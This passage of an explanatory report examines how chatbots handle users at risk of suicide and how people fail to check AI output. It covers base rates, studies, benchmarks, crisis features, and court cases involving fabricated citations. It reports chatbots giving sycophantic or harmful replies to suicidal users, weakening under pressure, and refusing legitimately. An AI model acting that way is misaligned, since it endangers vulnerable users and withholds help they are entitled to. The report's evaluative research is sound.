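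The estimate also doesn't show a trend, and DT Next's *Moral hazard* criticises OpenAI for leaving out historical comparisons that would have shown whether things were improving. One reason may be that the company began looking late. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable with this one, so a later rise or fall could be due to a change in method.

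### How many users would die anyway

Some people who use chatbots will die by suicide even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. Suppose that a billion people use them and that 9 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, which is roughly the rate for the world:

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year.

That is about 1,700 a week. The calculation assumes that the billion are different people, that their number stays steady for the year, and that they die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. The last assumption is the least certain. Young children rarely use chatbots and very rarely die by suicide, which would make the rate among users higher than the general rate. Older people have high suicide rates in many countries and probably use chatbots less, which would make it lower. The rate also depends on which countries the users live in. If it were 6 or 12 per 100,000, the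 yearly total would be 60,000 or 120,000.

Most of these people would have used a chatbot recently because they use one regularly. If one in ten had mentioned suicidal thoughts to it, there would be 9,000 records a year of such conversations with people who later died, even though we are assuming the chatbots had no effect on any of them. Some of those records would contain replies that look terrible in hindsight.

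The number of lawsuits is tiny by comparison. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about two dozen lawsuits accused ChatGPT of guiding people to suicide or other self-harm, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In October Tech Justice Law, which represents families, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A rise in lawsuits doesn't show that more people are dying, since more people may go to court because of publicity or because relatives have found old chats.

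But the small number of lawsuits doesn't show that chatbots are safe. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among a billion users by 1%, there would be 900 more deaths a year, 18 times the 50 expected lawsuits. A 1% decrease would mean 900 fewer deaths. Nobody could detect either change by counting cases, because many families never see the chats and prevented suicides produce no cases. Chatbots could also cause hundreds of deaths and prevent hundreds of others, with almost no change in the total.

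This is an argument against counting cases, but reading them can still be useful. A full transcript may be strong evidence about a chatbot's effect on one person, even though 50 transcripts are weak evidence about the average effect on a billion people.

### Evidence of harm and of benefit

Clinical records are one way to look for harm without relying on lawsuits. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients of a Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. They found a few dozen patients whose chatbot use may have had harmful consequences. The most common problem was worsening delusions, but some patients also had worsening suicidal thoughts. Clinicians who knew the patients wrote these notes, and they were not trying to win a case, as lawyers are when they draft a complaint.

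Even so, the Danish study can't show how common such harm is. Doctors record chatbot use only if a patient mentions it and it seems relevant, so the search would have missed many cases. It would have missed benefits even more often, because a patient who felt calmer after a chat may have no reason to mention it. The study also didn't compare these patients with similar patients who didn't use chatbots, so we can't tell whether those recorded as getting worse after using one would have got worse anyway.

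Surveys of young people are more favourable. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and about 93% of those found the advice helpful. Scientific American, discussing a Pew survey of teenagers, suggests that they may turn to chatbots instead of a person because chatbots are always available, seem empathetic and sound confident. People with a mental health condition may be even more likely to use chatbots for support. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a survey in which 49% of users who reported such a condition did so.

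People can benefit from feeling helped without being any safer. They often rate sycophantic chatbots highly, so a high rating for mental health advice could partly reflect the chatbot's agreement with the user. Most of McBain's respondents were dealing with ordinary distress, and the survey had no question about whether the advice affected suicidal thoughts.

The most direct evidence of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts should not be dismissed, because a person who was about to attempt suicide may know better than anyone what stopped them, and a chatbot that replies at three in the morning may reach someone who would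 not call a crisis line.

The survey also doesn't show that Replika prevents 30 attempts for every 1,000 users. The students had chosen Replika and kept using it, so the sample excluded anyone who had quit because it upset them. Suicidal crises often pass within hours, and some of the 30 might not have attempted suicide even without Replika. Only people who survived could answer the survey, and families' lawsuits over deaths concern only people who didn't, so each source leaves out the cases that would most contradict it.

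Chatbots have probably worsened some people's crises and helped others through theirs. The evidence is too weak to show which happens more often, or whether this differs among adults, teenagers and people with psychosis.

### A study that could settle the average effect

Researchers cannot ethically give suicidal people a chatbot that they expect to be harmful. They could, however, study a safety improvement that a company already plans to release, since no user would get a worse chatbot than the current one. The company would release the improvement to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else, and independent researchers would compare the groups' suicide attempts, emergency visits and deaths.

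Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 9 in 100,000 users die by suicide each year and that the improvement prevents a tenth of these deaths. Researchers would need to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If they instead followed people whose messages showed signs of danger, and their suicide rate were 500 in 100,000, about 300,000 in each group would be enough. OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million such people use ChatGPT every week.

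Linking chat accounts to medical and death records would probably be a bigger obstacle than the size of the study, because people in crisis may not want a company or a university to do that. Consent is essential, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. A country with national health registers would be the easiest place to start. The researchers would also need to publish in advance which outcomes they would measure, so that the company could not highlight a fall in suicide attempts while ignoring that deaths had not fallen.

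This trial would show whether one version of a chatbot is safer than another, but not whether people would be better off without one. To study that question, researchers could compare people who died by suicide with living people of the same age and sex who had similar diagnoses and earlier attempts. Reviewers would read both groups' chats from the preceding months without knowing who had died. If harmful replies were much more common among those who died, that would be good evidence that chatbots had made crises worse. It would not be proof, because people in a deepening crisis may ask more dangerous questions and get worse replies as a result. The reviewers could reduce this problem by comparing people who asked similar questions but received different answers.

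## Responding to a user who talks about suicide

People in crisis are already writing to chatbots, so companies can't wait for a trial to settle whether chatbots cause or prevent suicides. When someone types that they want to die, the chatbot has to recognise the danger, choose a reply, keep to it throughout the conversation, and point the person to human help. The company also has to decide whether to tell anyone else.

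### Detecting the danger

Companies usually detect suicide risk with both the chatbot itself, which reads the conversation before it replies, and a separate classifier. Anthropic, for example, runs a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide. A separate classifier keeps working even if the chatbot has started to go along with the user's despair, but it may miss the context. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, who referred to something they had explained earlier. The classifier missed the danger in the later messages, but the chatbot recognized it and offered crisis resources.

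Chatbots miss hints more often than plain statements. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model play teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and examined the reasoning that some of the chatbots wrote before replying. When a teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the chatbots treated it as a safety concern about 69% of the time, compared with 89% after a full disclosure. In nearly all the cases where they missed the warning sign, they mentioned the detail in their reasoning but did not connect it to any danger.

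Waiting for a clearer sign delays the response. Models tested on the Chinese group chats in *SuiChat-CN* (2026) were poor at recognising suicide attempts until they had seen most of the conversation.

### How many alerts are right

A classifier typically produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it acts. Suppose the company monitors 1 million users for a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate. Suppose also that the classifier detects 95% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The sensitivity and specificity are hypothetical.

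The classifier finds 1,425 of the 1,500 and misses 75. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%,

or about one in eight. As with a test for a rare disease, most alerts are false because so few users are at risk.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The accuracies in this table are illustrative too.

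| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 1 in 35 |
| Middle | 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 1 in 8 |
| High | 80% | 99.8% | 1,200 | 300 | 1,997 | 3 in 8 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds 60 more people at risk but adds 39,940 false alerts, or about 670 for each extra person found. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what an alert does. An unnecessary crisis-line card takes up a few seconds of a user's time, so showing it to 670 people to reach one more may be justified, but sending 670 families an unnecessary message about suicide is not. A company should therefore use a low threshold for showing the card and a much higher one for contacting anyone else. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its classifier had let through some content it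 should have blocked, usually because it underestimated the severity, and said it was adjusting its thresholds.

A second check also helps to remove wrong alerts. Ash's classifier starts with a fast model that catches as much as possible, then uses a slower language model to weed out mistakes. If a second check kept 90% of the correct alerts at the middle threshold and dismissed 95% of the wrong ones, about 72% of the remaining alerts would be right, but the system would miss about 140 more people at risk.

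Human reviewers could do this job for only a small share of alerts. At the middle threshold, 900 million weekly users would produce about 10 million alerts a week.

### Choosing a reply

The most cautious option is to decline to discuss suicide and show a standard message with a crisis number. This keeps the chatbot from supplying dangerous information or acting as a therapist, and it is easy to check. But *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can find an outright refusal invalidating, and that it may even worsen their symptoms. Someone who discloses suicidal thoughts for the first time and gets a standard message back may conclude that there is no point in telling anyone.

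Answering as if nothing were wrong is worse, because a factual question can mean something very different when it comes from someone who has just described wanting to die. Companies have mostly settled on a middle course. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request and respond carefully to the rest. Anthropic's protocol has Claude remain supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people, because Anthropic considers reducing isolation and making someone feel heard critical to stabilising a crisis.

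This middle course is probably the best option, but it requires the chatbot to ask questions. Clinical guidance that Mock and colleagues cite supports asking about immediate safety, intent, access to means and available support. If a user writes that they can't see the point any more and the chatbot offers only sympathy, it won't find out whether they are in danger tonight or have had a bad week. Chatbots are noticeably weaker at exploring risk than at clinical judgement. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 combinations of model, prompt and settings, which averaged 79.9 out of 100 for exploring risk and 99.8 for clinical judgement. The worst combination scored 22.1 for exploring risk.

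A chatbot needs to plan how to respond to a risk as well as recognise it. In the SAFE-Teen conversations, an automated grader failed 66% of replies when the chatbot's reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan every necessary step, and 14% when it identified the risk and planned every step. Some of this gap may arise because cases that are easier to answer well are also easier to plan for.

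When a chatbot deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Respecting a refusal is usually polite, but a good friend would bring the subject up again later. Repeating a phone number in every message is not a good way to do that, because it can feel like another way of ending the conversation.

### Keeping to it over a long conversation

A chatbot that replies well at the start of a conversation may reply badly later on. The best evidence comes from Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They took 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, and inserted them at different points in therapy transcripts and invented conversations, up to 200 speaker turns in. They then had 49 models and eight clinicians classify the statements.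 They scored the answers with F1, which reaches 1 only if a model or clinician finds every suicidal statement and raises no false alarms.

Scores fell in every model family as the conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better but still declined, so a test on short conversations will overstate how well a model does later. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the beginning and at 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat that average at 200 turns, so a model whose score declines isn't necessarily worse than a clinician.

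The decline among the top models depended on what people had been talking about, not just on the length of the conversation, and it was largest in adversarial conversations. Simply repeating the model's instructions recovered about 89% of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts, but only 38% in one kind of adversarial conversation. The study measured detection, and a model that detects a suicidal statement can still reply badly.

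Anthropic's own tests, published in December 2025, show a similar gap. Three Claude models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that clearly signalled risk. In longer conversations, the figure was 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5, up from 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also assessed more in the longer tests, such as whether the models asked clarifying questions without being overbearing, so length is not the only difference. Anthropic also had the models take over real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

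OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the two figures must come from different tests or measure improvement differently. The announcement doesn't give the starting level, so a 50% gain could mean going from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

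The same update deals with danger that spans several chats. Someone might describe despair on Monday and ask a question on Tuesday that looks harmless on its own. ChatGPT can now draw on "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the model that was then the default improved its safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. However, the company now holds a note about a person's worst moments, and a mistake in that note could distort later answers. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, which seems a reasonable compromise if the company keeps to those limits.

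### Offering a crisis line or a person

Claude.ai shows a banner that directs users to a helpline for their region, through a network that covers more than 170 countries. Claude may also offer a digital safety plan, which Anthropic describes as a short personal plan for getting through moments when thoughts of suicide or self-harm come up. In Gemini, a card lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line in one touch. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) explain in *An update on our mental health work* that this option stays available for the rest of the conversation, which is sensible because someone who isn't ready to call at first may be ready later.

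A crisis line lets the user talk to a trained person at any hour, and nobody they know has to find out, but its staff is limited. If one in 20 of the roughly 1.35 million people a week implied by OpenAI's estimate contacted a helpline, helplines would receive more than 67,000 contacts a week. Google has promised $30 million over three years to help crisis lines expand.

A friend or relative can stay with someone overnight, which a helpline can't do. The chatbot can help the user decide whom to tell and what to say, but it should first ask who is safe to confide in. Telling a teenager to talk to their parents is bad advice if the parents are the reason for the crisis.

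### Deciding whether to alert someone else

Alerting someone without waiting for the user to do it can save a user who is too distressed to ask for help, but it also takes away the user's control over who learns about a private disclosure.

| Who learns of the danger | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | The user keeps control and may speak more freely | Someone who can't bring themselves to call gets no further help |
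| A parent | A parent can check on the child at once and arrange care | Teenagers may stop confiding, and an abusive parent could make things worse |
| A contact the user chose | The user agreed in advance and picked someone they trust | People who hide a crisis may never choose anyone |
| Emergency services | They can act when the danger is immediate | A false alarm can be frightening, and the company may not know where the user is |

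OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the third option works for adults. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. The alert says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no part of the chat.

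Advance consent and human review make this much easier to defend than an automatic alert. Warning the user is honest and lets them reach out first, though it may lead some people to stop writing. An hour is quick for a human review but can be too slow for someone in immediate danger.

For teenagers, the parent rather than the child chooses to receive alerts. OpenAI notifies parents with linked accounts in limited high-risk situations, but Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, reports that they can't read private chats. Parents who receive an alert can still check on their child without seeing the chats. This privacy matters because, as Mock and colleagues point out, adolescents often fear that if they tell a provider about self-harm, the provider will call their parents.

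Calling the police or an ambulance without the user's consent is best kept for specific and immediate danger. At the middle threshold in the classifier example, seven of every eight such calls would be for someone who wasn't at risk. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control*, OpenAI's plans for teenagers included possibly involving law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress.

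### Safeguards for teenagers

A company can give teenagers extra protection only if it knows which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that users enter automatically if the system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give their age as 13 to 17. OpenAI began rolling it out on 18 August. Adults placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). Age estimation involves the same trade-off as risk detection, because a system that classifies users as teenagers more readily protects more teenagers but also makes more adults prove their age to a chatbot company.

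ChatGPT for Teens limits harmful content about self-harm and eating disorders, reminds users to take breaks, and avoids romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can set Quiet Hours and receive safety alerts, which now also cover eating disorders. The headline *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) suggests that the chatbot avoids the subject of suicide altogether, whereas OpenAI describes age-appropriate protections. Those would be better, since a blanket refusal would turn away the teenagers who most need a reply. Break reminders make sense for someone who has been chatting all evening, but they could feel like a dismissal to someone describing a crisis.

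Google's protections for minors stop Gemini from acting as a companion, claiming to be human or using language that simulates intimacy. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s on Claude.ai, and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A company that bans children doesn't have to design for them, but those who get around the ban use a product meant for adults. When Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, Claude offered crisis resources and kept to its position when testers pushed back. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because Claude can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to other help.

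The companion service Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Smaller mental health apps have a poor record. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) covers a study in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis.

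### Testing single answers

The best-known test of single questions is a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, and clinicians rated each one by the risk that someone could use the answer to enable a suicide. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers. Because the clinicians rated only the questions, the study measured whether a chatbot became less willing to answer as the risk rose, not whether its replies were kind or useful.

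ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered the questions with very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with very low risk. The three chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish between the risk levels in between. *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. Gemini seldom answered anything, including basic questions about statistics. Counting only dangerous answers makes Gemini look safe, even though nobody is protected when it refuses a student's question about suicide rates.

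Those models dated from 2024. Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test on newer ones, without the extra safeguards of the ChatGPT app. GPT-5 directly answered high-risk questions 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, so newer models aren't always more cautious. Ash never directly answered a high-risk question, but it also answered only 5% of the very-low-risk ones, which by RAND's standard is the same weakness Gemini has. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, and they emphasise how seldom it gave direct answers.

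### Simulated conversations

Simulations let researchers test how a chatbot handles a crisis that unfolds gradually. In *K-Bench*, GPT-4o played the patients in 200 cases of up to 20 turns, involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. The tested models' overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100. Their scores for judging and exploring risk ranged from 52 to 96, with Claude Fable 5 highest. Telling models to act therapeutically mainly helped the weaker ones, and giving models more time to reason did not improve scores on average.

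Vowels and colleagues checked that their simulated patients resembled real users, but they compared them only with real conversations from people who showed no risk. The check therefore can't show that the simulated suicidal patients were realistic.

The SAFE-Teen results, from November 2026, are much less favorable. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the researchers expanded them into 983 versions in which the teenager disclosed more or less, accepted or declined help, or pushed back when the chatbot set a limit. Without special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria. With a system prompt that gave the user's age range and asked for extra care, they failed 24.9%. Individual chatbots' failure rates ranged from 14.0% to 62.4% without the prompt and from 7.5% to 43.6% with it.

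These rates don't mean that 43.3% of conversations went wrong. Mock and colleagues count a chatbot as failing a criterion if it fails in any version of the scenario, and each scenario has about nine versions. If a chatbot failed in 10% of conversations, independently each time, it would fail in at least one of nine versions with probability

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%.

Counting the worst version is defensible, since a safeguard should work whether a teenager argues or agrees. But it partly explains why SAFE-Teen's results look so much worse than those of *K-Bench*.

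The prompt worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond to self-harm stayed near 75%. Mock and colleagues based the prompt on OpenAI's principles for under-18s, so these results suggest that knowing a user's age may not help a chatbot recognise indirect signs of risk. They did not test ChatGPT for Teens itself, which has further safeguards.

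Pressure from the user also increased failures. Without the prompt, failures on diagnosing mental illness, advising on medication and helping with substance misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a limit. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it. Teenagers who resist in these ways may be the ones who most need a chatbot to be firm.

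### Checks on real conversations

Real conversations contain language that nobody thought to simulate, but someone has to find the rare dangerous ones. Stamatis and colleagues took 20,000 random Ash sessions and had a language model flag possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800. Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught

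456 ÷ (456 + 80) ≈ 85%

of the known cases, well below the 95% in the worked example. Fortunately, the chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The other three involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent. This is good evidence for having two detectors, because one caught most of what the other missed.

The true number of missed cases could be higher, because clinicians reviewed only the conversations that the first model flagged. The researchers also raised the threshold for review in the second half of the study. A conversation from September's sessions was reviewed if the model flagged it in at least one of four attempts, while one from December's sessions needed at least three flags. The fall from three missed interventions to none may therefore be partly due to a less thorough search.

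OpenAI also monitors real conversations, and estimated in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Outsiders can't check this estimate, and OpenAI didn't publish how common such replies were before or after the update.

### Disagreement among clinicians

All these scores depend on someone's idea of a good reply. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists use the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that came from differences between the replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists' reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on which quality of the reply they were rating, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

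The psychiatrists' ratings differed because they took different approaches, not because they were careless. In interviews, one put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and another focused on cultural context. The first might favour an immediate referral, which the second would mark down for ending the conversation. If a company averages their ratings, referrals and replies that continue the conversation may both get middling scores, and the chatbot learns neither approach properly.

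Other studies found much better agreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.77 among six clinicians who used a detailed form to grade 90 simulated conversations. All six worked for the same company, Spring Health. In *K-Bench*, clinicians agreed on 98.2% of the items about clinical judgement but gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. The most likely explanation is that clinicians agree more often about something visible, such as whether the chatbot offered a helpline, than about how much danger someone is in or which approach is best.

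Agreement percentages can also make experts seem more consistent than they are. OpenAI reports that its experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. If two experts each approved 70% of replies at random, they would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Automated graders don't solve this problem. The one in *K-Bench* matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time, but that doesn't show that the consensus was correct.

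### From good replies to better outcomes

These tests measure what a chatbot writes, not what happens to the user. A user may read a perfect reply and still not call anyone, or feel so well understood that they put off seeing a doctor. A reply that breaks the rules may also help. In one of the three Ash sessions that counted as failures, the chatbot calmed the user down without offering crisis resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone. One grateful message doesn't prove the reply was safe, but it shows that following the procedure is different from helping the person.

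Companies could learn more without waiting for a trial large enough to measure deaths. They could randomly vary the timing and wording of the crisis card, then count how many users contact a helpline. Helplines could ask callers who consent whether a chatbot referred them, then follow up a week later to ask how they are. This would show which version of the card leads more people to talk to someone, though that version might not prevent more suicides.

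## How well people check what a chatbot tells them

The most common safeguard against a chatbot's mistakes is to keep a person in charge. OpenAI's staff, for example, review an alert before it goes to a user's trusted contact, and a human arbitrator reviews an AI's draft before issuing an award. This works only if the person notices the chatbot's mistakes, and experiments and court records suggest that people often miss them.

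### Automation bias and what a useful check needs

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People may act on a wrong answer, as when a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist. They may also miss something because the machine's output left it out, as when a judge never learns of a witness missing from an AI summary.

Skipping a check is often reasonable. Suppose one in 100 of a chatbot's citations is wrong and each takes five minutes to look up. A paralegal who checks them all will spend, on average, more than eight hours for every error found. After a morning of correct citations, many people would start to skim.

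A better chatbot can therefore lead to worse checking. If a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, 5% of the answers are still wrong after the review. If a newer model gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewer has grown bored and catches a tenth of the errors, 1.8% are still wrong. The result is better than before, but the review contributes almost nothing, and the reviewer would probably miss a rare and disastrous mistake.

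To catch errors reliably, a reviewer needs:

- knowledge of the subject that didn't come from the chatbot
- enough time to use that knowledge
- access to the sources, such as a trial transcript or the patient
- the power to reject the answer without getting into trouble for the delay
- a reason to look, such as a penalty for mistakes or a memory of earlier ones.

A review can be useless if even one of these is missing. For example, a radiologist with ten seconds per scan has too little time to apply their knowledge.

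### Experiments on accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people were given puzzles whose obvious answer tends to be wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to an AI assistant could ignore it, but they consulted it on more than half of the questions. The researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right.

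In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with the assistant than without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when its answers were wrong, so some people gave up a correct answer they would have found by themselves. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* that across all three experiments, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time.

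Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's judgement as their own rather than delegating a single step, as they would by giving a calculator a sum. They present it as going further than automation bias, but both create the same practical problem for anyone who relies on human supervision, because nobody has evaluated the answer.

People catch more of a chatbot's mistakes when they have a reason to check its answers. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that this raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. The same participants were offered both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

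There is good evidence that feedback matters even without money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. Some people got a chatbot that had always argued for the right answer, and others got one that had always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers conclude that a chatbot's record made no difference in that case.

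In a trial run, students answered 47% of these questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to check the chatbot against. True arguments had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident. People in the last experiment trusted chatbots more than human advisers (83% against 65%).

Most chatbot users are like the group without feedback. Someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice never finds out how the job would have gone, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly didn't notice that they had lost money. Advice may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. This is a serious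 problem for supervision, because reviewers are often most useful when they say they can't confirm something.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, measured by Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. The combinations usually beat people working alone, so the AI helped the people more than they helped it.

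According to MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches, combinations of people and AI tended to succeed in tasks where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The first result makes sense, because overruling a machine helps only if you can tell when it is wrong. Someone who is worse at the task than the machine will often overrule it when it is right.

The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, ending only seven months after ChatGPT's release. Models have improved enormously since then, so the exact figure of 0.23 is probably out of date. The reason for it has become more important, however, because AI now outperforms people at more tasks, and the older experiments found that adding a person lowered accuracy on tasks of that kind.

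Later research on medical professionals is more encouraging. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI models was more accurate than using either alone, because people and models made different errors that cancelled out. A doctor who is instead asked to approve a model's diagnosis reads its answer first and is likely to repeat its errors, which removes much of the benefit of having two opinions.

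Professionals can also lose the knowledge that makes their review worthwhile. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research on endoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look inside the body. The research found that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. A hospital that keeps doctors in charge as a safeguard may therefore need to give them regular practice working without AI.

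### Fabricated citations and testimony in court

There are many well-documented failures to check a chatbot's claims in court, where people should be good at checking. Judges and lawyers are trained to check sources, and they can look up most cases in minutes.

On 30 June 2025 the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, released a ruling in a securities lawsuit. Some of the quotations in the ruling didn't exist. Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrators that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the chambers' policy. An early draft had then gone onto the public record before the usual reviews, which include a citation check. Defence lawyers pointed out the mistakes on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the ruling.

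The chambers of Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, made a similar mistake that July. A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that temporarily blocked enforcement of a state law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*, the order referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case. Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said this order, too, was an early draft that had not gone through review. He replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

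Nobody in Neals's chambers opened the quoted cases, and nobody in Wingate's compared the draft with the parties' filings. Both judges describe these checks as skipped, rather than done badly. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the rulings. If so, each judge either didn't read the ruling or read it too quickly to notice the problem.

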